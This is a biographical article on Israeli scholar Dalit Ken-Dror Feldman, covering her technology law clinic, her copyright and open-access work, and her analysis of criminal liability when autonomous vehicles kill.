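# Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman: Israeli scholar of copyright, technology and AI law

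## Education, academic posts and the Haifa technology law clinic

Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman is an Israeli lawyer and computer scientist at the University of Haifa who works on copyright, information law and the law of artificial intelligence. Since 2009 she has run the university's Law, Technology and Cyber Clinic, a course in which law students work on real technology-law matters under supervision. She is also scientific manager of the Center for Cyber Law and Policy in Haifa and heads its subcenter for biometric research. Her work on AI law covers criminal responsibility when a self-driving car kills someone and the law of deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to seem authentic. In both areas she asks how far existing criminal law applies. She came to these subjects after about a decade of work on software licences, copyright and public access to research.

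### Degrees and early work

Ken-Dror Feldman studied law and computer science in a joint programme at Haifa. In 2001 she received an LL.B. with highest honours and a B.Sc. in computer science with honours. She wrote in *Dr. Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman*, a short profile for the university, that studying the connection between law and technology after that "was a natural choice". In a student paper from 2001, she asked whether Israel's 1984 research and development statute was desirable in its current form. The paper won a prize for student work in law and technology, according to the University of Haifa's *נושא המחקר* ("Research topic"), a Hebrew CV from her years as a doctoral student.

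She joined the Israel Bar in 2002. From 2000 to 2002 and from 2005 to 2010, she worked as a research and teaching assistant in intellectual property, patents, evidence and professional ethics for lecturers at seven Israeli universities and colleges. She earned an LL.M. in commercial law from Tel Aviv University in 2008, with a thesis on whether the open-source movement offers a worthy alternative to property rights in software.

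In her doctoral thesis, completed at Haifa in 2018, she proposed a national policy for open access, the practice of making research publications free for anyone to read online. Niva Elkin-Koren, a Haifa law professor with whom she had founded the clinic, supervised the thesis.

Her doctoral CV lists twenty talks and panels between March 2008 and May 2013, nearly all on copyright, libraries, open access or Creative Commons licences, which are ready-made licences that authors use to let others reuse their work. Her stated interests at that point included intellectual property, software law, information law, evidence, legal ethics, cyber defence and online terrorism, but not AI, so her interest in security is older than her interest in AI.

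By 2018 the order of her research interests had changed. A conference page from that year, the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *Dalit Ken Dror Feldman*, lists the regulation of AI and of unmanned aircraft first, ahead of cybersecurity, intellectual property and open access. The talk on that page dealt with criminal liability for autonomous vehicles. Her own profile now lists data, privacy and cybersecurity, then AI (in transport and in deepfakes, a later addition), followed by intellectual property, open access, information law and legal ethics, so it still includes her main earlier fields.

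### The deepfake fellowship and later posts

In 2020 Ken-Dror Feldman won a Golda Meir fellowship, a postdoctoral grant from Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology, to study deepfakes. She held it in 2020–2021 at Reichman University in Herzliya, formerly the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC). Karine Nahon of Reichman supervised the project with Ran Gilad-Bachrach of Tel Aviv University, according to the University of Haifa's *Dalit Ken Dror Feldman*. Ken-Dror Feldman describes her supervisors as experts from computer science, communication and government faculties, and her subject as the social and legal implications of the technology. In 2021 she gave a keynote on deepfakes at a cyber defence conference initiated by the Israeli embassy in Finland.

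The table lists Ken-Dror Feldman's main degrees and posts, as well as a national forum on access to knowledge that grew out of the clinic's early work.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | LL.B. in law and B.Sc. in computer science | University of Haifa |
| 2002 | Member of the bar | Israel Bar Association |
| 2008 | LL.M. in commercial law | Tel Aviv University |
| 2008–09 | Co-founder of the clinic; begins teaching software law | University of Haifa |
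| 2009 to present | Head of the clinic | University of Haifa |
| 2009–2025 | Co-director, forum for access to knowledge | Joint forum of Israeli universities and colleges |
| 2018 | Ph.D. in law | University of Haifa |
| 2018 (in post that year) | Lecturer | Zefat Academic College |
| 2020–2021 | Golda Meir postdoctoral fellow | Reichman University, with Tel Aviv University |
| Present | Scientific manager; head of the Subcenter for Biometric Research | CCLP, University of Haifa |

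### Teaching and legal ethics

She began teaching in 2008–09 as an outside lecturer in software law at the Haifa law faculty. In 2010–11 she co-taught a master's course on ethics for lawyers in public service. From 2011 she also taught a course on legislation, ethics and deviant conduct in the handling of information in Haifa's department of information and knowledge management. By 2018 she was also lecturing at Zefat Academic College in northern Israel.

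The Haifa Center for Law and Technology, a research centre in the law faculty, now lists two courses under her name. "Intellectual Property" introduces trademarks, patents, designs and copyright, and covers practical questions such as who owns an invention that an employee makes at work. "Information and Cyber Law in the Age of AI" covers data governance, algorithmic decisions, cyber threats, digital surveillance, AI-generated content and the accountability of automated systems. It also covers how the law balances innovation against privacy and freedom of expression.

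Ken-Dror Feldman has also worked in legal ethics, the rules of conduct that bind lawyers. She taught courses on the subject and wrote opinions for the National Ethics Committee of the Israel Bar Association. She was already writing these opinions as a doctoral student. The university now describes both the courses and the opinions in the past tense, but she still lists legal ethics among her research fields.

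### HCLT and CCLP

Ken-Dror Feldman has worked with two research centres in Haifa. The older one, the Haifa Center for Law and Technology (HCLT), is part of the law faculty and promotes research on law and technology, particularly intellectual property. The Center for Cyber Law and Policy (CCLP) focuses on cybersecurity as a legal, social and technical problem, and works in partnership with the Israeli National Cyber Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency.

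HCLT was the first centre in Israel for the study of law and technology, according to the University of Haifa's *The Haifa Center for Law and Technology*. It runs a master's programme in the field and wants its research to give legislators a scientific basis for regulating new technologies. According to its *About Us* page, HCLT also belongs to an international network of internet research centres, and the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University hosts the network. The network's European branch held a conference in Haifa on the legal and ethical implications of AI, and Ken-Dror Feldman's *Killer cars?* (2019), an essay on criminal liability for autonomous vehicles, was a follow-up to it.

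The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy (CCLP) began when Israel's National Cyber Bureau chose the University of Haifa to lead it because of the university's combined expertise in law, the internet and society, according to the university's *Cyber, Law and Policy* (2021). Both of Ken-Dror Feldman's current posts are at the centre. She is its scientific manager and the head of its Subcenter for Biometric Research, according to the centre's *Dr. Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman*.

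Biometrics is the identification of people by bodily traits such as the face, the iris or a fingerprint. The subcenter supports applied research on it, with an emphasis on digital identification and security systems in use, and organises professional events with the Cyber Directorate, according to the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *Welcome to The Center for Cyber Law & Policy*. An earlier head, Orr Dunkelman, is a Haifa computer scientist who specialises in breaking and testing ciphers; the center's *Prof. Orr Dunkelman* lists him as the subcenter's academic and research director. Ken-Dror Feldman, who now holds the post, is a lawyer who also has a computer science degree.

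The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy teaches regularly. Its *Third Israeli Biometrics School* ran online on Mondays from April to June 2025, with two guest lectures at each meeting. Anyone could attend for free, and Haifa students could earn academic credit.

The other is research funding. Under the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *Call for Proposals 2026* (2026), issued jointly with its biometrics subcenter, faculty members could apply for up to 100,000 shekels for a year, or up to 150,000 if the project was mainly about biometrics. Graduate students could apply for up to 50,000. Every proposal goes to peer reviewers, then to the centre's scientific committee, and the centre and the subcenter's steering committee must approve the final decision.

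Two of the call's three themes concern AI, and the third is quantum and post-quantum security. The first theme is AI as a weapon, which covers adaptive malware, attacks on AI-based defences, and the legal problem of attributing an attack that a partly autonomous system carries out. The second is defenders' use of AI, where the centre asks for research on human oversight, bias, and due process when automated systems affect people's rights. The National Cyber Directorate, a state security agency, collaborates on the call, so it is helping to pay for research into the legal limits on the kind of tools such agencies use.

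### How the clinic works

Ken-Dror Feldman and Elkin-Koren founded Haifa's technology law clinic in the academic year 2008–09. It was the first of its kind in Israel, according to the University of Haifa's *Law, Technology & Cyber Clinic*. Students learn by handling real people's legal questions, and a qualified lawyer is responsible for the quality of the work. They take part for a full academic year and also attend a seminar on the subject. Ken-Dror Feldman has led the clinic professionally from the start, and Michal Gal, a Haifa professor of competition law, is its academic adviser.

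The university has variously called the clinic the intellectual property clinic, the Law and Technology Clinic, and the Law, Technology and Cyber Clinic. It has described Ken-Dror Feldman as the clinic's legal supervisor, head or director, though the job seems to have been the same throughout.

The students mainly write position papers, which are reasoned statements of what the law is or ought to be on some point. In September 2015, for example, seven students prepared seven papers in response to requests to the clinic. The papers appear in an older version of the University of Haifa's *Law, Technology & Cyber Clinic*. Topics included whether an organiser can forbid photography at an event, when a photographer must get credit, and whether copyright protects a table or a graph. Other papers dealt with changes to a logo or to an architect's work, folk music, and liability for linking to a website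 that infringes copyright. The clinic warned that the papers stated the law as of that month and did not replace advice on a specific case.

The clinic also gives initial legal advice to nonprofit organisations and entrepreneurs. It was a partner in iLINC, a European network of law incubators funded by the European Commission. Its purpose was for legal clinics to advise technology start-ups whose founders could not yet afford a lawyer. Four European institutions, including Queen Mary University of London and KU Leuven, ran the project.

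The clinic's third kind of work is for legislators and officials. It drafts bills and responds to those drafted by others, and its students compare Israeli law with that of other countries as part of this work. In 2012, for instance, it commented on a proposed amendment to copyright law about technological protection measures, the digital locks that stop people from copying a file. It also responded to the Israeli Patent Office's call for views on whether software should be patentable. These papers are evidence of what the clinic argued for, but much weaker evidence of its influence, since ministries are free to ignore the comments they receive.

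Most of the older projects concern intellectual property. Students advised the National Library on putting its collections online, maintained the Israeli Creative Commons licences, studied "trolls" (owners who use their rights mainly to extract payments) and examined how online service providers enforce copyright. In a project on cyber-terrorism, students examined how protection against attacks affects privacy, free speech and due process, and proposed solutions for Israel in light of international and foreign law.

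The clinic's range is now much wider. The Haifa Center for Law and Technology's *The Law, Technology & Cyber Clinic* lists copyright and intellectual property alongside big data, national security, the liability of platforms and suppliers for cyber abuse, and human rights in relation to both cyber and AI. These are areas the clinic is ready to take on, and its students may not have worked on all of them. The university mentions projects on AI and human rights only in general terms. The most concrete example of AI work is the research on autonomous vehicles that Ken-Dror Feldman carried out with the clinic's help and presented in 2018.

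In 2009 Ken-Dror Feldman, Elkin-Koren and Orit Fischman Afori, a copyright scholar at the College of Management, founded a forum of Israeli universities and colleges to promote access to knowledge. They directed it together until 2025, according to Fischman Afori's *Short CV Orit Fischman Afori* (2026). Opening up higher education is still one of the clinic's projects.

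## Copyright, open source software and access to knowledge

A recurring question in Ken-Dror Feldman's early work is when a copyright owner's exclusive rights should give way to public access. The answer depends a good deal on who decides. A programmer who publishes open source code chooses to share it. A lecturer can copy a chapter without the owner's consent if the law treats the copying as fair use. The state can require open publication as a condition of funding research.

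### Open source and Creative Commons licences

At a workshop in Haifa in March 2008, Ken-Dror Feldman raised the question of her LL.M. thesis, whether open source can replace the property regime in software. She applied it to the Free Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind the best-known open source licence. The University of Haifa's record of her question does not include her answer.

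Under the property regime, copyright covers a program as soon as someone writes it, and only the owner may copy, change or distribute it. Many companies also keep secret the source code, which is the version that people can read and edit. An open source developer keeps the copyright too, but publishes the source code with a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change it. Some licences, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a changed version to release its source code on the same terms. A company that breaks this condition loses its permission to copy the program, so the developer can sue it for copyright infringement. Without copyright, the company could distribute an improved version and keep its source code secret.

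Copyleft is an odd alternative to property because it depends on copyright. Permissive licences, which require little more than credit, depend on it much less. Neither kind of licence settles the usual argument for exclusive rights, that some programs would never exist if nobody could charge for copies.

Creative Commons licences apply the same technique to text, images and music. In December 2010 Ken-Dror Feldman lectured on both kinds of licence at a club at the Technion, Haifa's technical university. According to Creative Commons' *Commercial Use in Social Media*, she was the coordinator named in a grant application from the Haifa Center for Law and Technology. The center planned to define "commercial use", which some Creative Commons licences forbid, for Israeli law. It is unclear, for example, whether a blogger who earns a few shekels from advertising makes commercial use of a photograph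 by reposting it.

### Fair use: a privilege or a right?

A licence helps only if the owner is willing to grant one. Without a licence, users in Israel long had to rely on the British Copyright Act of 1911, which allowed "fair dealing" with a work only for the purposes it listed. A new Copyright Act, passed in 2007 and in force from May 2008, replaced that list with an open-ended standard.

*The New Frontiers Of User Rights* (Elkin-Koren, 2016) traces the start of the change to an earlier case, a 1993 Supreme Court dispute over a satirical work that used Donald Duck. The Court accepted satire as a form of criticism, one of the listed purposes, and then borrowed four factors from American law to decide whether the use was fair. Disney still won, because the use was commercial and might have cost it money.

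Section 19 of the new Act permits fair use for "purposes such as" private study, research, criticism, quotation and teaching. A judge must consider at least four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the character of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's value and potential market. Some courts also require the user to credit the author. The section sets no safe amount of copying and no formula for weighing the factors. The justice minister may define safe uses by regulation, but by 2016 no minister had done so.

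This is awkward for a university, which has to decide about a great many chapters and articles and can be sure it decided correctly only if someone sues and a judge agrees. A librarian who refuses a lecturer's request runs no legal risk. Elkin-Koren and Fischman-Afori argue in *Rulifying Fair Use* that an open standard can adapt to new circumstances, but that the resulting uncertainty may deter people from lawful uses. Even defendants seem to have been wary of relying on fair use. Elkin-Koren reports that only 11% of the online copyright suits filed in Israel from 2010 to 2013 included a fair use defence.

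Ken-Dror Feldman and Meital Duvdevani, also of the University of Haifa, presented "Facilitating Access to Knowledge by Asserting Users' Rights" in Berlin in October 2010. They asked what kind of entitlement fair use is. According to a conference summary from the Freie Universität Berlin, they used a distinction that goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. If fair use is a privilege, a person may use the work and the owner has no claim to stop it. If it is a right in Hohfeld's strict sense, the user can also force the author to make the work accessible. For example, a privilege would let a lecturer quote from an e-book behind a digital lock, but only a right would oblige the publisher to help open it.

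The decision in a recent Israeli lawsuit had moved the law towards recognising a user right. Ken-Dror Feldman and Duvdevani thought the decision too radical and feared that it could backfire. They argued that such a right would destroy the balance between users and creators, and they wanted copyright law to change gradually. Their position is more cautious than their title suggests, and its drawback is that a privilege is of little use to someone who cannot get past a digital lock.

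Elkin-Koren later took a position that sounds bolder, arguing that courts should treat fair use as a user's right and not merely as a defence, and that online platforms should build it into their enforcement systems. She noted in *Fair Use Week 2015* (2015) that the Supreme Court of Canada had spoken of users' rights as early as 2004. The two views may be compatible, because a court can read users' rights generously without requiring any author to hand over a copy.

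### The code of best practices

Ken-Dror Feldman ran the Forum of Accessible Education with Elkin-Koren and Fischman Afori. The forum tried a gradual solution, in which universities and colleges would agree on what fair use meant in teaching and then all act on it. This led to the forum's *Code of Best Practices for Use of Works in Teaching and Research*, which 25 institutions helped to write or adopted. It is unclear how much of the code Ken-Dror Feldman drafted. Her two co-directors wrote the main article on it, from 2010, with Amira Dotan and Ronit Haramati-Alpern. Ken-Dror Feldman explained the code in Turin in June 2010 and to Israeli librarians in March 2011, when she spoke about course packs and online syllabuses.

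Under the code, a history lecturer could include 50 pages of a 300-page monograph, a journal article and a photograph in a printed course pack without asking or paying the publishers. The lecturer must first declare that the course needs the material, and the library must have lawful access to at least one copy of the book. The code treats copying about one-fifth of a book as fair, so up to about 60 pages of this one would qualify. The article can be included in full, and so can the photograph, because part of a photograph would be of little use to the class. The university prints the pack only for students on the course, charges them the cost of production and credits the authors.

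If the lecturer adds two more articles from the same issue of the journal, the rule of thumb is no longer enough. Someone at the university has to weigh all the factors, and can refer a hard case to a committee. A textbook also requires more care than a monograph because it was written to be sold to students. The one-fifth limit concerns quality as well as quantity, so 50 pages might be too many if they contain everything that makes the book worth buying.

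For an online version, the university must limit access to staff and the course's students, and end that access after the exams. It must also check that no free, lawful copy is already online.

The one-fifth figure came from the universities, not the Copyright Act, and the list of participants contains no publishers. The drafters were trying to give librarians a number while keeping the flexibility of section 19. They described one-fifth as the minimum that the law permits and expected many larger uses to be fair too, although they had said in their introduction that they did not intend to set a floor or a ceiling.

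### The publishers' lawsuit

A publisher could object that a student who gets the one important chapter in a course pack may never buy the book, and that a scholarly book in Hebrew has few other buyers. The code's drafters replied that a lost fee cannot count as harm in itself, because then no unpaid use would ever be fair. In their view, the test is whether the copy replaces the original. That argument is sound but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the copy may replace the book for a student who needs only that chapter.

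Two publishers, Schocken and the Bialik Institute, sued the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, claiming it had overstepped fair use. They settled in 2013. The university paid 300,000 shekels, then about $85,000, without admitting the claims, according to Law.co.il's *Unprecedented settlement in Israel clearly delineates fair digital use* (2013). In return, the publishers dropped their claims about past use and agreed that the university could use up to 20% of any of their books in a course, and whole articles, without permission or a fee. Students would need a password for the online material and would pay cost price for printed packs. The parties left e-books for later.

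Both sides claimed to have won. The newspaper *Haaretz*, which is affiliated with Schocken, reported that the university would compensate the publishers for infringement, while the forum called the settlement a "historic landmark". Law.co.il tended to agree with the universities, because the payment covered past events and bought no future rights, but it found "historic" somewhat excessive.

The terms are very close to the code, and a court approved them, but they bound only one university and two publishers. The agreement ran for four years, and unless the parties renewed it, it would lapse at the end of 2017 and would not count as a precedent. Law.co.il still expected that publishers who had accepted 20% as fair would struggle to convince a judge otherwise in 2018.

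An American ruling gives publishers a stronger argument. In a 2014 case about Georgia State University's online course readings, a federal appeals court held that a university must assess fair use separately for each work, including the risk that copies will replace sales. Israel's legislators modelled section 19 on American law and wanted courts to draw on American cases, so a publisher could cite this one against any rule that lets universities copy a fixed fraction of a work.

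*Taking Users' Rights to the Next Level* (Elkin-Koren and Fischman Afori, 2014) proposed that courts limit the liability of users who had reasonably complied with a code of best practices, without examining each use separately. Publishers could fairly object that users had written the code themselves.

The code affected everyday library work. The University of Haifa's *ILL code of practice*, which covers interlibrary loans, requires libraries that request items to follow the forum's guidelines.

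### Open access to research

Academics usually sign the copyright in their research articles over to a journal, and their university's library then pays so that they and their colleagues can read them. Ken-Dror Feldman's doctoral proposal for a national policy aimed to solve this problem. Her reasoning at the time is easier to follow in the University of Haifa's *Open Science* (2013), the interim report of a study she led with Elkin-Koren as a doctoral student.

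There are two main routes to open access. On the gold route, the journal is free to read, and the author usually pays a fee to publish. Readers get the finished article, but the fee moves the cost to researchers and gives journals a reason to accept weak papers. On the green route, the author deposits a copy of the article in an online archive or on a personal website, sometimes alongside publication in an ordinary journal. This is cheaper, but the publisher must allow it and the author must deposit the copy.

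The Haifa team surveyed Israeli academic publishers and researchers. Nearly all the publishers reserved all rights, and only one used a Creative Commons licence, for a single journal. Yet almost half the publishers had no contract or written licence from their authors. Israeli law requires a written document to transfer copyright or grant an exclusive licence. Many of those authors therefore probably still owned the copyright in their articles and could have put them online.

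Most of the researchers had heard of open access, but very few knew of any official policy at their own institution. Most would not pay to publish. The team found no significant link between researchers' fields and their knowledge of open access, though it had expected physicists and medical researchers to know more because their fields have long had open archives. The team concluded that Israel needed an official policy and a campaign to make researchers aware of it.

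One inexpensive remedy is an addendum to the publishing contract that preserves the author's right to post the article online, either immediately or after a delay. According to Creative Commons' *Facilitating Access to Scientific Publications*, Ken-Dror Feldman was the contact for a plan to build an online tool that would generate such addenda for Hebrew publications and ensure they were valid in Israel.

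She and Fischman Afori returned to the subject in *Reconceptualizing Open Access to Theses and Dissertations* (2022). They argued that open publication of theses should be mandatory worldwide, with certain exceptions, through a single network of public repositories. A small survey confirmed that no standard policy existed. Theses are a promising place to require open access because usually no journal's income depends on them. Still, a student who hopes to turn a thesis into a book or a patent may have a good reason to want a delay.

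Feigin and Lis Hacohen (2026), in *קווים מנחים לקידום מדיניות בנושא מדע פתוח (Open Science) בישראל* ("Guidelines for advancing open science policy in Israel"), describe Israel as having scattered open science initiatives but no national policy. They want a government task force to draw one up. The Israel Science Foundation, a major research funder, has joined an open publishing platform but does not require its grant holders to publish openly. The latest events Feigin and Lis Hacohen mention are from 2023, so their account is better evidence for the five years after the dissertation than for today.

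Many researchers have gone ahead without one. Hadad, Aharony and Raban, in *Policy shaping the impact of open-access publications*, studied Israeli publications from 2010 to 2020 and found that the green route accounted for the most open publications, though gold had recently risen. Open articles drew more citations throughout the period, perhaps partly because researchers try harder to open up their best work.

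### The National Library

The same conflict arose with older material when the clinic advised the National Library on putting its books, newspapers, manuscripts and recordings online. The Copyright Act lets libraries make certain copies for preservation, but showing a copy to everyone on the internet needs a separate justification. Copyright in Israel generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so the library has to know who wrote each item and when that person died. It cannot get permission for "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify or find. According to the University of Haifa, the clinic intended to publish its legal research so that other libraries and archives could use it.

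The clinic's 2015 position papers on graphs and photographers' credit concern everyday choices. A lecturer can copy a graph freely if copyright does not cover it, and failing to credit a photographer can make an otherwise fair use unfair.

In January 2019, Price (2019) reported in *New Legislation Allows Israeli Cultural Institutions Greater Freedom to Digitize Their Archives* that the law had changed in the direction libraries wanted. Ken-Dror Feldman has since worked on a newer kind of archive, projects that document war. She published an article on the legal aspects of such projects in 2024 with Fischman Afori, Michael Birnhack and Noa Diamant, according to Fischman Afori's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

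## Who is criminally responsible when a self-driving car kills

In research with the clinic in 2018, Ken-Dror Feldman examined whom the state should prosecute if a self-driving car kills someone, using Israeli law as the test case. In *Killer cars?*, a short essay for an internet research institute in Berlin in May 2019, she answered that it depends mainly on how much of the driving the car does.

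### Levels of automation and elements of a crime

Ken-Dror Feldman's argument concerns cars at levels 3 to 5 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. The scale starts at level 0, which means no automation. A level 1 car gives the driver some assistance. A level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a person still has to watch the road. From level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. A level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and a person must take over when the system cannot handle the situation. A level 4 car also works only in certain conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, while a level 5 car can drive anywhere.

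In *Autonomous Vehicles*, the abstract of her 2018 talk, Ken-Dror Feldman explained that a crime normally has a conduct element and a mental element. Someone must do what the law forbids, sometimes with a particular result such as a death, and must do it knowingly or intentionally. Under Israel's *Penal Law 5737-1977*, conduct includes a failure to act only if a statute or contract required the act. The accused must usually have been aware of what they were doing and what might result. If the offence includes a result, they must also have intended that result, been indifferent to it, or taken an unreasonable risk while hoping to avoid it.

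Negligence is enough only for some offences, none of which can carry more than three years in prison. A person is negligent if they were unaware of a danger that an ordinary person would have noticed. For strict liability offences, the prosecution need not prove intent or negligence. The English translation of these rules is old, but a Nazareth court still quoted the definition of criminal intent in Afik & Co.'s *Serious Crimes Case (Nazareth) 22205-06-23 State of Israel v. Dennis Mukin* (2025).

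The clinic research examined four kinds of offence: strict liability offences, driving under the influence of alcohol, negligent driving and vehicular homicide. The abstract doesn't give a conclusion for each, but they raise different problems. Drunk driving makes sense as a crime only if there is a driver, and one of the best uses of a self-driving car is taking a drunk person home. For negligent driving or homicide, the prosecutor has to find a person who was careless or worse. A strict liability charge avoids that problem, but the court can send someone to prison for it only if the prosecution proves fault.

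### The five suspects

Ken-Dror Feldman considers the user, the software company, the car manufacturer, the car itself and a hacker. She chooses between them by asking whether punishment would serve its purposes, which are to give offenders the proportionate punishment they deserve, deter other people, teach offenders not to reoffend, and rehabilitate them. She sees little reason to prosecute a suspect if punishment would achieve almost none of these.

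She also uses three models of liability from Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal law scholar at Ono Academic College in Israel. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, named them direct liability, perpetration via another and natural probable consequence. As Ken-Dror Feldman summarises them, the state could prosecute the car, the person or company who caused the car to commit the offence, or whoever should have foreseen the result. Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls putting machines on trial an "odd" consequence, but an inevitable one unless legislators change the basic definitions of criminal law.

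The second and third models do not quite match the closest rules in Israeli law. The Penal Law's rule on committing an offence through another covers using another person, such as a child, as an instrument. A car is not a person, but prosecutors hardly need the rule. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, point out that a programmer who deliberately makes a robot hurt someone has simply used a tool. The Israeli rule on foreseeable further offences applies to people already taking part in a crime, which nobody is doing in an ordinary crash. In practice, Ken-Dror Feldman's third model is therefore a form of negligence.

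She rules out holding the car criminally responsible "in the meantime", because it cannot feel or fear punishment. The state could shut it down and call that a death penalty, which might count as proportionate, but she finds this only a slight justification for punishing the car.

At levels 3 and 4, she assumes that a licensed, alert driver is on board to handle difficult situations. That driver is responsible under existing law, much like any other driver, but can argue that there was no time to react or that someone hacked the car. The state can also prosecute the manufacturer or the software company if their acts or failures caused the death.

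At level 5, she would not prosecute the passenger, who has no control over the car and may be a child or have no driving licence. Punishing the passenger would not teach anyone to drive better. The companies are more logical suspects if something was wrong with the car, since a conviction could make them and their competitors more careful. The owner is responsible only if they installed unverified software or hardware, or failed to install the relevant patches, and the death was a foreseeable result.

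A hacker who causes a death is liable at every level, and so is the software company if its security was poor.

### The Arizona crash

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a mobile device, according to *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024). Ken-Dror Feldman saw this as a new kind of accident. In the Tesla crashes she cited from China and Florida, the person killed was in the driver's seat.

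Her rules for levels 3 and 4 fit the case, because Uber had put someone in the car to watch the road. Vasquez could argue that there was too little time to act, but would have to explain why an attentive driver could not have stopped either. Volvo would be a suspect only if the car it built was faulty, and Uber would be a suspect if its own failings helped cause the death.

Convicting Uber of homicide under Israeli law would still be difficult. If an offence requires intent or negligence, the court must find it in someone whose position and authority in the company justify treating their fault as the company's. A junior engineer's carelessness might not be enough. For a strict liability offence, anything an employee does on the job counts, which would include the safety driver's conduct. A minor traffic charge could therefore be much easier to prove against the company than a homicide charge.

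In the real case, the criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019, two months before Ken-Dror Feldman's essay came out. In November 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, Vasquez. Prosecutors later charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to blame the users of autonomous vehicles rather than their developers. Ken-Dror Feldman's scheme supports prosecuting the driver, but it gives no reason to excuse the company because the driver was at fault.

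Suppose instead a hacker had switched off the car's ability to detect pedestrians. The hacker would be the main suspect, and the charge would depend on whether the hacker was trying to kill or playing a reckless prank. Uber's liability would depend on its security. Ken-Dror Feldman would consider prosecuting a software designer who had not used state-of-the-art protection, while Bo asks whether the programmer could have foreseen the attack and should have guarded against it. Bo's test seems better suited to attacks that don't alter the software. For example, a few stickers on signs and roads can make a self-driving car ignore a speed limit or swerve into oncoming traffic. Vasquez could also blame the hacker, but a hack does not excuse a safety driver for watching television.

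Now suppose the car was a privately owned level 5 model and the owner had ignored an update that improved its detection of pedestrians. Ken-Dror Feldman would allow a prosecution. The prosecutor would have to show that the pedestrian would have lived if the owner had installed the update, which may take a lot of expert evidence. The prosecutor would also face a legal obstacle that her essay does not mention. Ignoring an update is an omission, which counts under the Penal Law only if a statute or a contract obliged the owner to install it. An owner who tampered with the software could not use that argument, because tampering is an act.

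Existing traffic law may be stricter with owners than she is. According to TRDF, the Technion's research foundation, Israel's traffic ordinance presumes that the person who has control over a vehicle is liable. If "control" came to include owning a driverless car, an owner who had installed every patch might still have to rebut that presumption.

### Does level 4 need an alert driver?

Under the current SAE standard, a level 4 car does not need an alert driver as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for. If something goes wrong within those conditions, the system must bring the car to a safe state without human help. Ken-Dror Feldman wrote that there should be an alert driver until level 5, and others have described level 4 similarly. For example, Hadar (2021) wrote in *The Blame Game*, a report on an Israeli government consultation, that the human driver of a level 4 car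 takes control only in an emergency.

The difference matters because robotaxis are level 4 vehicles. A UN regulation approved in June 2026 covers cars at level 4 and above, including some without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to Globes' *Israel prepares regulation for robotaxis in 2027* (2026). A passenger in a car without these controls can hardly have a duty to take over the driving.

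In her defence, Ken-Dror Feldman makes the liability of a level 4 car's user conditional on that person still counting as a driver, and her summary assumes "a duty for an alert driver to be on board". Without that duty, all her arguments in favour of the level 5 passenger also apply to the level 4 passenger. Her argument holds if liability depends on the duty to take over rather than on the car's level. On that view, someone could be a driver for part of a journey and a passenger for the rest.

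At level 3 the driver does have this duty, but people are bad at fulfilling it. Bo describes automation bias, in which people who oversee a machine grow complacent and rely on it too much. A badly designed dashboard could also cause the driver to do nothing, which Bo thinks could relieve the driver of criminal responsibility. Rachum-Twaig and Perl (2025), in *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, add that drivers may fail because they are tired or lack information about the road situation. They propose treating the human in a level 3 car as a "supervisor", a new legal role. The supervisor would be liable only if the car had given adequate alerts and data about the road and its own state.

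Rachum-Twaig and Perl write about compensation and regulation, but their idea would also work in criminal law. Ken-Dror Feldman already lets drivers argue that they had no time to act. Under her rule the driver has to raise the problem of a late warning, whereas under theirs there is no liability without a good warning. Their rule seems fairer to a driver who was paying attention, though it would do less for one who was watching television.

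### Why punish a company but not a car?

Ken-Dror Feldman's reason for sparing the car also seems to apply to the manufacturer, since a company cannot feel or be afraid either. She does not discuss this, but Gless and colleagues offer a good reply. A fine on a company is aimed at the shareholders, members and managers who have an interest in its finances, and they can respond by spending more on testing. A car has no money, so its owner or some fund would have to pay its fine, and destroying the car would mean nothing to it because it has no will to live.

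The reply works for deterrence but less well for proportionate punishment, because shareholders who did nothing wrong will bear part of the fine. It also depends on the country, since Israel holds companies criminally liable, while Germany imposed only administrative fines on them when Gless and colleagues wrote.

Gless and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the car for a different reason: they think a robot cannot deserve blame because it cannot reflect on its past actions or judge them morally. A future machine that feared being switched off but had no idea of right and wrong would meet Ken-Dror Feldman's requirement and fail theirs. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) explores punishing AI directly when there is no identifiable human offender. Those cases are the hardest for anyone who would prosecute only people and companies, although it is unclear what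 a victim's family would gain from the conviction of a car.

### Who has to prove what

Ken-Dror Feldman says that drivers and companies can still escape liability by proving that they acted without criminal intent or negligence and "did everything possible to prevent the offense". This follows almost word for word section 22(b) of the Penal Law, which puts the burden of proof on the accused.

But section 22 applies only to strict liability offences. In a prosecution for negligent driving or homicide, the state has to prove the driver's or company's fault, and a reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal. The accused does not have to prove that nothing more was possible. The essay does not mention this limit, so a reader could easily conclude that a carmaker charged with homicide must prove its own diligence. The most likely explanation is that Ken-Dror Feldman, who had studied strict liability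 as one of her four categories, compressed several offences into one short essay. The defence she describes is sound for strict liability, but applying it to the other categories would leave the accused worse off than they are under the law.

Placing the burden on companies has a practical advantage because they hold the evidence. The Israeli Justice Ministry said in its 2021 consultation on damages and insurance that programmers cannot foresee how a learning system will drive in any given situation. According to Hadar's account, this makes causation and negligence impossible to prove. The consultation was not about criminal law, where the standard of proof is even higher.

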